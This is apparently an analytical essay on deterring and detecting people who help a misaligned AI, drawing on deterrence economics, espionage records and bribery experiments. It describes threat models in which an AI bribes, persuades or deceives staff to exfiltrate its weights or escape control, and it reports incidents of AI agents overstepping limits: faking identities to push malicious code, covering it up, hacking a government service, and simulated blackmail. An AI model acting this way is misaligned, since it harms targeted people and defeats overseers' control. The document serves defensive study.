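# How to Deter and Detect People Who Help a Misaligned AI

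## Why a misaligned AI would want human helpers

At companies that build advanced AI systems, staff decide where a system runs and what it may access, and they can retrain it or switch it off. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Many safety researchers expect that such a system, once capable enough, would try to escape human control, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off. It could attack the computers it runs on, and it could also use money, argument or lies to get people to help it. Research on how to deter and detect these helpers is recent and limited, and much of its evidence comes from older fields such as espionage, banking and war.

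A collaborator knowingly helps a misaligned AI against the people meant to control it, whatever the motive. An engineer who knowingly copies files for the AI is a collaborator whether he does it for money or because he believes the AI suffers in captivity, though the threat of a fine would affect him very differently in each case. An unwitting helper does a task for the AI without knowing its purpose. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an AI company's systems, premises or decisions. Insiders can be collaborators or unwitting helpers, but nearly all are neither.

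### What people can supply

An AI agent is a model that can act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, points out that an agent's independence starts from the tasks, credentials, tools and access that people give it. A misaligned AI that needs more than it was given has to either break in and take it or find someone to provide it.

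People can help a misaligned AI most directly by giving it credentials or approving its requests. A password, a higher permission level or a signature can quickly give the AI access that a technical attack might not gain in a month, and its actions then look legitimate in the logs. The AI would also need people for physical tasks, such as carrying a drive out of a building, taking delivery of chips, or restarting a server in a rented room, at least until robots can do these things reliably and in large numbers.

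An AI system is also not a legal person, so it cannot open a bank account, sign a lease or register a company in its own name, but a human partner can. The partner can hide what the system is doing, which is just as valuable, because the authorities have little reason to inspect a warehouse of computers that an ordinary firm owns on paper. Political support can protect the system on a larger scale. When a minister, board member or popular commentator argues for leaving it running, its controllers lose time, even if the argument is weak.

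A misaligned AI can be much more likely to find a human helper if the people who refuse don't report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has 2,000 employees and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bribe. If the AI can approach all of them and nobody who refuses reports it, the chance that at least one accepts is about 86 per cent. Now suppose that employees are just as likely to accept, but each person who refuses has a one-in-ten chance of reporting the approach. If p is the chance that a person accepts and r is the chance that a person who refuses reports it, the chance that the AI finds a helper before anyone reports it is p / (p + (1 − p)r), or about 1 per cent. This calculation understates the AI's chances because it assumes the AI approaches people at random, and an AI that works alongside the staff every day could choose better.

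### An engineer, a stranger and an official

Three invented cases illustrate these kinds of help. In the first, an engineer at an AI company has permission to move model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's restrictions. The AI, which she uses all day, tells her that she will be rich if a copy of it ever gets out. The payment is deferred and depends on the AI's success, so there is no suspicious transfer for a bank to find. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) lists what an employee in her position could do for the AI: raise its access privileges, pass it sensitive information or, at worst, take the weights out herself. The AI's difficulty is that few people have such access, and the company knows who they are.

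The helpers in the second case need no access. An AI with some money hires a man through a gig platform to rent a storage unit. It pays a second person to install used servers there and a third to put the electricity contract in her name. Each job is unremarkable and probably lawful on its own. None of the three knows they are helping a misaligned AI, so a long prison sentence for doing so knowingly would not deter them. The AI company's security staff have never heard of them either. Identity and payment checks might expose the arrangement, or one of the three might uncover it after noticing that the client never appears on a call.

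In the third case, an official must sign an emergency shutdown order. She asks for a second technical opinion and schedules a meeting for Monday, which gives the AI three more days to copy itself elsewhere. An outside observer can't tell whether she took a bribe, was persuaded by the AI's arguments, or is being careful about switching off something that hospitals use. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes this case worse because one corrupt official can then block it, although the same requirement protects the company against a single corrupt engineer who tries to move the AI's weights.

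### Where the concern comes from

In a 2019 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources and AI systems that do what they want could use a matching one. For example, if the unaligned AI can make money by trading, the group can too. People start with nearly all the money, land, computers and legal authority, so on this assumption an unaligned AI should end up with roughly the small share it began with. Christiano treated the assumption as an approximation and spent much of the essay on ways it could fail. Discussion of the essay raised one failure that involves collaborators, in which people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

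Human collaborators undermine the argument's starting assumption about who holds which resources. An engineer who hands over the weights changes that balance greatly in one night. It is less clear that the AI can outbid a company for her help. The company can partly copy the AI's bribery by paying her well and rewarding her for reporting any approach from the AI. It can also put its offer in a contract that a court will enforce, which a system planning to break the law cannot do. But the AI can promise her a share of whatever it hopes to seize, which a lawful employer cannot match because that property belongs to other people.

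In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, who has written on AI risk for many years, listed "interaction and bargaining with human factions" among the ways an AI could take over, along with cyber attacks, hacking and the control of robotic equipment. A faction can be much bigger than one engineer. A government afraid of losing to a rival might accept military technology from an AI and give it protected premises in return. Criminal law would do little to deter such a government, because it makes its own laws and the bargain might well be legal within its borders.

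The 2025 risk analysis by Dassanayake and colleagues is the most systematic treatment of helpers inside an AI company. They consider only a misaligned AI working inside the company that built it. They argue that it would probably try to manipulate staff, that it would probably succeed within a few years unless companies built defences against manipulation, and that success could be catastrophic. They describe three methods. Incentivisation uses bribes or threats to change what it is rational for the target to do, persuasion changes the target's beliefs or values, and deception plants a false belief. They say a bribe would be a promise of future reward, and that it might work because frontier companies attract ambitious people, a small fraction of whom might compromise security for extreme personal gain.

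That last step is conjecture. The paper gives no estimate of the fraction, which would be hard to measure. It notes that ethical constraints may prevent experimenters from testing bribery, blackmail and coercion on human volunteers, and suggests using AI stand-ins for the targets. As evidence that models would try, it cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Blackmail in a simulation differs considerably from bribery in a real office. The paper also judged that mid-2025 systems were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation.

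Even so, a small fraction is enough to cause trouble. The paper gives one in a million per year as an example of a tolerable risk that a model gets its own weights out. If one person in a thousand in the workforce would help for money, the risk is far higher than that unless something else stops the AI from approaching them or stops them from acting.

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a second AI reading the conversations between the system and the staff should catch bribes and threats more readily than lies or plausible arguments, because an offer usually has to be stated. They concede that a clever system could hint. They also say such a monitor would not easily catch an employee who sincerely comes to believe that the AI has moral standing and deserves its freedom, because no money changes hands and the argument may seem sound.

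### What agents had done by late 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed data leaving a research machine through Tor, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. They ran it 122 times, with internet access open and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

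In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Changes to such a project need approval from a maintainer, a person who looks after it. The agent researched the maintainers, submitted its change, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve it. A GitHub user then publicly identified the code as malware. The Record reports that the agent responded by rewriting the code's history, calling the malicious part an accident, and arranging more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent had also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

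This is documented evidence that an agent which needs a human's approval may target that human. It is weaker evidence about misalignment, because the agent was pursuing the task its testers had set, though by means they had not foreseen and did not want. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI found the same conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. According to a passage of AISI's technical paper reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The account also comes from AISI itself. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests, though AISI has said it intends to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

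One person's refusal stopped the agent. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on a single person's judgement.

A month earlier, another agent had bypassed people altogether. Live Science reports that on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public healthcare spending was blocked from information it wanted and broke into an Australian government statistics service instead.

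Neither account describes a collaborator. If the maintainer had given in, he or she would have been an unwitting helper, and AISI mentions no offer of payment. The two incidents are therefore evidence about deception and hacking, but they don't show how many people would knowingly side with an AI for pay. The best available evidence on that question is how people have responded to offers from other people, in spying and ordinary corruption, along with a growing body of experiments on AI persuasion.

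### How long people would matter

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that deterring and detecting human helpers deserves much effort. An AI far more capable than any human organisation could break into the systems it needed, earn or steal its own money and direct robots to do the physical work. It would need very few people, or would need them only at the start, to get a first copy onto computers that its developers could not reach. That copy could then pay for more computers and run more copies. AI agents can already give each other some of the help that people would provide. In the AISI tests, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

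The objection is probably right about the long run. If so, defences against collaborators matter only from the time an AI can make an offer that somebody believes until it no longer needs anyone to accept. No one knows how long that period would last. Dassanayake and colleagues expect their own safeguards to have a similar limit. They argue that once systems approach the ability of human experts, it becomes hard to show that any set of controls will hold, and safety has to rest on evidence that the system would not attempt the attack.

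The period in which an AI needs human help can be decisive even if it is short. If the AI needs people only for its first escape, whoever refuses that first request may determine the outcome, and security around a few hundred insiders matters more than any later effort to police the general public. Companies also partly choose how long the period lasts. Each time they hand an approval over to software or staff a data centre with robots, they remove a point at which the AI would have had to ask a person. As the same authors note, employees currently still make the final decisions, which makes them targets but also means that their refusal can be effective.

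Defenders benefit less than it seems when a misaligned AI needs only a few helpers. An AI that must win over half a ministry will almost certainly approach someone who reports it, but one that needs a single engineer can wait, study the candidates and approach only those most likely to agree. A defence that works for nearly everyone may then fail on the one person the AI recruits.

### Four defences

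Criminal and sanctions law would punish people who knowingly help a misaligned AI and would block payments to and from it. AI companies would monitor insider risk by vetting staff, looking for signs of recruitment and giving colleagues a safe way to report an approach. Approval rules designed on the assumption that some operators are colluding would require consent from enough authorised people that a corrupt few could not carry out a dangerous action alone. Norms agreed before anyone receives an offer would make clear that people who help a misaligned AI will lose the trust of colleagues, employers and the public.

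## When a penalty can outweigh an offer, and when it cannot

To deter a self-interested collaborator, a government or company has to make the expected penalty for helping the AI outweigh what the AI offers. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) sets out economists' standard way to compare the two. It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected benefit depends on the gain, the chance of conviction and the punishment, which Becker converts into an equivalent sum of money. A prison term costs an offender the earnings he gives up plus the value he puts on his freedom, so the same sentence generally costs a well-paid engineer more than it costs someone on a low wage.

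A person who cares only about the average outcome gains from the offence if the payment b is greater than dS, where S is the penalty in money terms and d is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the offender. Becker notes that if deterrence were the only aim, a state could cut crime almost at will by raising the chance of conviction close to 1 and making the punishment exceed the gain. He then argues that a state would usually stop short of this because policing and punishment are costly too. Much of his essay is about how many offences a society should tolerate, but it might not be able to tolerate even one theft of an advanced AI's weights.

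### Adding the AI's chance of winning

Becker's rule assumes that the state will survive to carry out the punishment. Someone who helps a misaligned AI might doubt that, and so might a rebel. Gordon Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, argued that people decide whether to join a revolution mainly by the rewards and punishments they personally expect, weighted by how likely these are. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, turns this argument into a formula, in which a rebel is punished only if the government survives and, if he joined for a post in the next government, gets it only if the current one falls.

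The same reasoning applies to people who help an AI, though neither economist was writing about AI. Let q be the chance that the AI wins, meaning it gains enough power that nobody can punish its helpers. If d is now the chance of capture and punishment when the AI loses, the expected penalty falls from dS to (1 − q)dS. The AI can also promise a payment, B, which it would hand over only after winning. If c is the person's trust in that promise, on a scale from 0 to 1, the promise is worth cqB to her.

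She may have other reasons to refuse. Let m be the moral cost of helping, expressed as the sum that would just make up for it. Let L be her own loss if the AI wins, since she has to live in the resulting world, if she lives at all. She suffers that loss with probability q if she helps. If she refuses, the AI may win anyway, with the somewhat lower probability q − Δ. Helping therefore adds only ΔL to her expected losses, where Δ is the amount by which her help raises the AI's chances. Putting the terms together, she helps if

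b + cqB > (1 − q)dS + m + ΔL

A potential helper decides based on her own estimates of these quantities, so an AI can change her decision without offering her more if it exaggerates its prospects or hides its intentions.

### A worked example

The values in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose S is $10 million, d is 0.9, q is 0.05, and the other terms on both sides are zero. The expected penalty is then 0.95 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $8.55 million, and any payment above that tempts her. If the AI looks as likely to win as to lose, so that q is 0.5, the expected penalty drops to $4.5 million.

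This assumes that she keeps the money even if the authorities catch her, but they may seize it, which is called forfeiture. *Economic dimension of crimes against cultural-historical and archaeological heritage* (2020) sets out a similar version of the economic model, credited to Freeman, in which an offender enjoys the gain only if he escapes. In the example, the chance that the AI loses and the authorities catch her is 0.855, so she keeps the money with a probability of only 0.145. The payment b then tempts her only if 0.145b exceeds $8.55 million, so b must be more than about $59 million. At q = 0.5 she keeps the money with a probability of 0.55, and the threshold is about $8.2 million. Forfeiture therefore raises the payment needed to tempt her almost sevenfold when the AI looks likely to lose, but less than twofold when its chances look even.

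If the AI promises to pay a helper only after it wins, no one will be able to seize the payment. But the helper gets nothing if the AI loses, so the AI has to promise more than it would pay up front.

| How the AI pays | Smallest tempting offer at q = 0.05 | Smallest tempting offer at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Now, and she keeps the money after capture | $8.55 million | $4.5 million |
| Now, and the authorities seize the money on capture | about $59 million | about $8.2 million |
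| Only if the AI wins, and she fully trusts the promise (c = 1) | $171 million | $9 million |
| Only if the AI wins, and she gives the promise one chance in ten (c = 0.1) | $1.71 billion | $90 million |

*Illustrative values: S = $10 million, d = 0.9, all other terms zero.*

Even at q = 0.05, where the deferred sums look prohibitive, the AI can promise them at no cost today. The main limit is whether she believes the promise, since no court would enforce it and an AI that had already won might have no further use for her. History gives her some reason to doubt it. *On the tendency of revolutions to devour their own children* observes that genuine revolutions often turn violence on their friends as well as their enemies, and argues that punishing the supporters who contribute least can drive the others to do more.

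People probably also trust a promise less as it gets larger. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes the same problem in the reverse case, where people offer an AI resources in return for not rebelling. An AI that has an even chance of taking over the universe, and values resources in proportion to their amount, would accept only an offer of more than half the universe. It might not believe that people would hand over so much.

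Better detection cannot stop a large enough offer from tempting her, because d cannot exceed 1. If she keeps the money after capture, any payment above (1 − q)S tempts her even when capture is certain. In the example, that limit is $9.5 million at q = 0.05 and $5 million at q = 0.5. Forfeiture raises the limit to (1 − q)S/q, which is $190 million at q = 0.05 and $10 million at q = 0.5. When capture and forfeiture are both certain, she keeps a payment made today only if the AI wins, so it is worth no more to her than the same amount promised for after the AI wins, if she fully trusts the promise.

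A government can raise S, but not indefinitely. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), a study of drunk drivers, notes that doubling a prison term may not make it twice as bad for the offender, because people give less weight to the distant future, and that a large fine means little to someone who could never pay it. If a person already faces life in prison and the loss of everything she owns, a harsher law can add little to the penalty, while the AI can keep raising its offer.

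### When the AI seems to be winning

The (1 − q) in the formula means that a penalty deters less as people come to expect the AI to win, even if the law and the police stay the same. The change can be abrupt. Suppose, with the same S and d, that the AI offers each of a hundred officials $6 million, which they would keep even if caught. They all refuse until their estimate of q rises above one-third, and then they all accept. If a few early defections push the other officials' estimate past that point, they will accept too.

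Apolte's model has the same dynamic among people who differ in how much they fear punishment. As more of them turn disloyal, the government looks less likely to survive, the expected punishment falls, and others join. Disloyalty spreads through the whole group if people expect it to exceed a critical level, and dies away otherwise. The government could still stop the spread by threatening a harsher punishment, but it may be unable or unwilling to carry out a threat that severe.

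People who threaten penalties may not notice when their threats stop working. Kuran (1989) notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who had organised the revolution from exile. An AI's collaborators would mostly act in secret, so nobody could count them. That might slow any rush to join them, but it would also let the AI invent collaborators. The agent in the AISI incident faked endorsements, and a more capable system could try to persuade an official that half her department had changed sides.

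A punishment that arrives before the outcome is settled avoids much of this discount. Suppose that half of the $10 million penalty comes within weeks of capture, in forms such as arrest and the loss of a career, and that the authorities are just as likely to catch her whichever side eventually wins. At q = 0.5, the payment needed to tempt her then rises from $4.5 million to $6.75 million. Researchers have usually neglected the speed of punishment, partly because its effect is ambiguous in theory, since someone facing an unavoidable prison term might reasonably want to get it over with. But a collaborator has a good reason to prefer delay, because the AI might win before her trial.

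### The helper who thinks she makes no difference

Even a catastrophic L may do little to deter her if she thinks her help barely changes the chance of an AI takeover. If she would lose the equivalent of $20 million in a takeover and thinks her help raises its chance by one in a thousand, ΔL is $20,000. A man who rents out a storage unit might put Δ at one in a million, if he considered it at all, which makes ΔL $20. An engineer who can copy the weights has less reason to think her help matters so little, because the attempt may depend on her. But she can still tell herself that someone else will do it if she refuses, and the AI has a strong incentive to encourage that belief.

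Tullock similarly argued that one participant hardly affects the result of a revolution, so the benefit to society has very little weight in the decision to join. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* concludes that people need large rewards tied to their own participation. This also works against the AI, because someone who would welcome its victory gets that victory whether or not he helps. A shared cause may therefore bring the AI many sympathisers but few helpers, unless the AI also pays people or convinces them that they are needed.

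The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö (2007), in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, accepts that a threat can hold back people who care only about themselves, but argues that those who care about others have no reason to ignore a tiny chance of affecting millions of them. If several million people would benefit from a revolution, a one-in-a-million chance of making it succeed may be worth taking. He adds that a revolution requires many different tasks, and that few people may be able to replace a given person in one of them.

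His point can change the sum greatly when applied to an AI. Suppose she would give up one dollar to spare each stranger from an AI takeover. With eight billion strangers and a Δ of one in a thousand, that concern is worth $8 million, nearly as much as the expected penalty in the worked example. This holds only if she believes that a takeover would be bad for other people and that her refusal might help prevent it, so a company has reason to tell its staff how much depends on a single approval.

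### Certainty against severity

The inequality multiplies d by S, so a person who considers only average outcomes would respond equally to a 10 per cent rise in either, but actual offenders don't seem to. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in his 2017 chapter *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He finds little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost.

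Much of that conclusion rests on five studies of imprisonment. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower than those of comparable people with one such conviction, a moderate effect for such a heavy threat. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent deterrent effect. Offending in Florida did not fall measurably at 18, when adult courts and heavier penalties begin to apply. In a national survey, young men who reached the age of adult responsibility raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less. The clearest success was in an experiment on unpaid fines, where the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive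 to pay.

In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, doubling police patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls to the police about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly by being present, and much less by tracking people down afterwards.

More recent reviews largely agree with him. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of decent legal jobs, but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. But *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), a Cambridge University Press post introducing a book on the subject, argues that most research overlooks how certainty, severity and speed interact. In the inequality, for example, no sentence, however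 long, deters someone who is sure of escaping it. Punishment can also backfire. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, lists 13 ways it might affect offending, eight of which would increase it.

There are two main explanations for why the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's model, raising the chance of conviction deters offenders more than increasing the punishment by the same percentage if they enjoy risk. Nagin points instead to consequences that the law does not impose, such as family disapproval and lost social standing, which can follow an arrest whatever the court later decides. An engineer whose employer catches her copying weights may never work in the industry again, even if a jury acquits her.

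Forfeiture gives certainty a further advantage over severity, even with someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk. Raising d makes her both more likely to suffer the penalty and less likely to keep the money. In the worked example at q = 0.05, increasing S by one-ninth raises the offer needed to tempt her from about $59 million to about $66 million, while increasing d by the same proportion, from 0.9 to 1, raises it to $190 million.

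It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to collaborators, because it comes mostly from street crime and from people who stood to gain far less than these sums. Nagin recounts that when German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, which suggests that visible policing matters less for offences that people commit quietly at a desk. A value of 0.9 for d is also optimistic. As Nagin notes, the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of capture, prosecution, conviction and sentencing. If each is 0.8, d is only about 0.41. At q = 0.05, the tempting offer then falls to about $3.9 million if she keeps the money after capture and about $6.4 million if she forfeits it.

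### People who don't calculate

Few people would multiply probabilities by sums of money before answering such an offer. Becker anticipated some of this criticism. His approach requires only that people tend to respond when benefits and costs change, and he wrote that it did not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* finds some support for that tendency in research on how people perceive the law. People know the penalties imperfectly, but they are sensitive to changes in enforcement, especially for conduct relevant to them. The inequality is therefore more useful for predicting whether a change makes people more or less likely to accept an offer than for predicting the exact sum at which someone gives in.

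Mistakes about probability can help either the company or the AI. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes an argument by Durlauf and Nagin that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so that when the perceived risk of detection is very low, a small change in it can have a large effect. That would help a company whose monitoring catches few people. But the same tendency might make an offer from an AI that is unlikely to win more attractive. If the person in the worked example treats a 5 per cent chance that the AI wins as 15 per cent, the deferred payment needed to tempt her falls from $171 million to $51 million.

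Money also matters less to people the more of it they have, which works in the defenders' favour. Someone's hundredth million changes her life much less than her first. Suppose that no fortune could benefit her more than ten times as much as the penalty would hurt her. The AI's apparent chances then matter more to her than the size of its offer. At q = 0.05, a deferred payment would have to be worth more than 17 times the penalty, so no promise is big enough. At q = 0.5, it would need to be worth only nine-tenths of the penalty, and a fairly modest fortune would do.

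Moral refusal fits the inequality least well. Writing it as m implies that enough money would overcome it, but many people may have no such price. They would not consider betraying their colleagues for money, just as they would not consider selling one of their children. For them m is infinite, so no payment tempts them and a penalty adds no further deterrence. Estimating how common such people are requires evidence from spying and bribery.

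The moral term can also be negative. Apolte's model allows for rebels who value taking part whether or not the revolution succeeds, and someone who believes that the AI deserves its freedom may value helping it in the same way. In the worked example at q = 0.05, he will help without being paid if acting on that belief is worth more than $8.55 million to him.

### Four tests for a defence

A defence against collaborators should be checked against larger offers and deferred payment. A large enough offer will outweigh a fixed penalty, whereas a rule that requires several people's consent may force the AI to bribe more than one of them. If the AI only promises to pay later, banks have no transfer to stop.

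A penalty may not deter an engineer whom the AI has approached in secret. If nobody else knows about the contact, the chance of detection, d, may be close to zero, and then the length of the prison sentence hardly matters. A penalty may also fail to deter her if the AI seems to be winning. A locked door or a missing second signature would still stop her, whatever she believes about the future, provided that the people who control these safeguards have not changed sides too.

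## What studies of spying, bribery and persuasion show about recruitment

No one has documented a case of a person knowingly helping a misaligned AI for pay. The closest cases are Americans who gave or sold secrets to foreign governments. Many betrayed an employer that had vetted and trusted them, as an engineer who misused access to model weights would. Experiments on bribery and honesty allow more controlled comparisons, but with far smaller sums. Recent research on AI persuasion and on users' attachment to particular models concerns people who might help without being paid.

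### Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a US Defense Department research centre, covers 209 Americans who spied, tried to spy or intended to. Most of the cases are classic espionage, in which secret information goes to a foreign government, but the study also includes people who leaked secrets to the press, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. Herbig used newspapers, books and other open sources, and grouped people by when they began.

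| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (pleasing or helping someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

*Number of people with each main motive, from Herbig's data.*

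Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209, or about half, and the only recorded motive for 53. It has become less important since the 1980s, but it still played some part for 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group. The figure of 28 per cent in Herbig's summary makes the decline look larger than it was, because it is money's share of all the motives she lists for that group, and many people had several. Divided loyalties, meaning a commitment to another country or cause, were the main motive for almost as many of the 67 as money was. Herbig warns that judgements about motive are subjective, and that for some spies the only evidence is how they justified themselves after their arrest.

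Of the 207 spies Herbig could classify, 120 volunteered and 87 were recruited. The volunteers most often began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to contact. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30.

An AI company therefore has to worry about employees who approach the AI as well as those whom the AI approaches. An engineer who wants to sell something to an AI already talks to it at her desk, so she doesn't have to risk being filmed by the FBI on her way into an embassy. If her employer keeps a record of those conversations and has a person or a program read them, she is more likely to be caught than she would be at most embassies. An employee could also come to see the AI as a friend, and a friend can recruit someone without the introductions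 and cover stories that a foreign officer needs.

### What spies earned and how they were caught

Herbig found information on payment for 172 people, of whom 94 received nothing. Of the 94, 46 went unpaid because the authorities intercepted them before they passed anything on, and another 24 acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and did not ask for money. Of the 78 who were paid, 60 made less than $100,000, 14 made between $100,000 and $1 million, and four made more.

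These sums are tiny compared with those in the worked example, where the smallest tempting offer was $4.5 million. The people who accepted them risked a great deal, and 21 of those in the study went to prison for life. Some probably thought that nobody would catch them. Others may have needed money badly, or had a grievance that weakened their moral objections to helping or even made them want to help. They may also have hoped for much more than they received. Whatever the explanation, an AI would not always need a large offer to find a helper, and a company that watches only for enormous bribes would miss most cases like these.

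The authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 spies before they passed on any information, but 56 spied for five years or more. The share who spied that long fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 18 per cent in the latest. Herbig calls this heartening, although anyone who started recently and has not been caught would not be in her data.

Surveillance and tips account for about 60 per cent of the detection methods that Herbig records, and tips alone make up more than a quarter. This suggests that tips from colleagues, relatives and accomplices are about as useful as monitoring equipment. However, Herbig counts methods rather than people, since investigators may use several on the same person, and she notes that agencies often conceal how they caught someone.

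A more basic limitation is that the study includes only people who spied or tried to, so it cannot show how many others received an offer and refused. Herbig also expects that other spies remain undiscovered.

### Ames and Hanssen

Herbig names Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, as the only person who began spying in the 1980s and made a million dollars or more from it. Ames was in debt in April 1985, when he first offered the Soviet embassy in Washington information for $50,000. According to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 report on the case, the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million by May 1989 and told him that it had set aside about $900,000 more.

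Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent arrested in 2001, had a similar arrangement. According to the FBI's affidavit, his handlers paid him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds and told him that about $800,000 more was in a Moscow bank for him. But Hanssen told them in one letter that both sides knew the money was not really put away for him, except in a vague accounting sense.

Hanssen had little trust that he would receive the deferred payment (a low c in the earlier inequality), but he kept spying, perhaps because he had already received so much in cash. Both men would have had to get to Russia to collect the rest, but they went to prison for life. Their cases are good evidence that a buyer can hold back much of the payment without losing the seller, but poor evidence that someone would commit the same crime for a promise alone, which is what an AI without money would be asking.

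The KGB's promises were also easier to trust than an AI's would be. The KGB paid its agents regularly and could offer them somewhere to live. Eight people in Herbig's study defected before prosecutors could try them. A misaligned AI would have no record of looking after earlier helpers, and the helper would be relying on a system that had just shown it was willing to deceive its own developers. The AI might build some trust by making small payments on time.

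Ames bought a house with cash on a government salary, which should have exposed him years before he was caught. A spy can't spend money that is still being held for him in Moscow. Deferring a helper's payment in the same way would hide her from her colleagues as well as her bank.

### Small bribes in the laboratory

Unlike records of spies, experiments can show what happens when the bribe is larger or the risk greater, because experimenters can vary one condition at a time. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) paired students at the University of Bonn, with one in the position of a firm and the other in that of a public official. The instructions called them only player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery.

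The same firm and official played 30 rounds together. In each round, the firm could send the official up to nine units of money, which the experimenters tripled because a given sum means more to an official than to a firm. If the official accepted, she kept the money whatever she did next. She then chose between an option that gave both players 36 units and one that gave the firm 56 and her only 30. A selfish official would always choose the first, so a selfish firm would never send a bribe.

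Eighteen pairs played each of three versions of the game. In the simplest, officials made the choice that favoured the firm 65 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the bribe was larger. The pairs had formed stable corrupt relationships even though no contract could enforce them. In the second version, each choice that favoured the firm also took three units from each of the 16 other people in the session, so the total harm exceeded the pair's gain. Officials still favoured the firm 65 per cent of the time.

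The third version kept the harm to others and added a 0.3 per cent chance, with each accepted bribe, that both players would lose everything they had earned and sit out the rest of the game. The rate of favourable choices fell to 44 per cent, the average bribe offered fell by about 35 per cent, and officials rejected more of the bribes.

That drop is surprisingly large. Someone who accepted a bribe in all 30 rounds faced a total risk of 8.6 per cent. A person who cared only about average earnings would have taken that risk for a gain of 9.4 per cent, and regular bribery paid at least a third more than honest play. The participants also underestimated the risk, as 24 of the 27 usable questionnaires contained more underestimates of the cumulative risk than overestimates. A small chance of losing everything therefore deterred people more than a concern for average earnings alone would predict.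 This is encouraging for the use of forfeiture and penalties such as the end of a career. But the participants stood to lose an average of about 33 Deutschmarks (€17), and plenty of bribery continued despite the threat.

The second version is less encouraging. If people ignore harm to 16 others in the same room, they may also ignore a small increase in the danger to billions of strangers. Tännsjö argues instead that those who care about others will take it into account. The evidence is mixed. *Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment* revisited the result, and Abigail Barr and Danila Serra, who wrote it, later reported that participants offered and accepted fewer bribes when third parties stood to lose more. An engineer who understood what an escaped AI might do would also find that harm harder to forget than a three-unit deduction from someone behind a curtain.

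Students in a laboratory know that someone is watching them and that the game will soon end. To find out how much this matters, Armantier and Boly ran the same experiment in three settings (*Comparing Corruption in the Laboratory and in the Field*, 2013). In each, a candidate offered the person marking an exam a bribe for a better grade. Two versions took place in laboratories, one in Montreal and one in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso (Boly, *External Validity*). In the third, also in Ouagadougou, the graders did not know that they were in an experiment.

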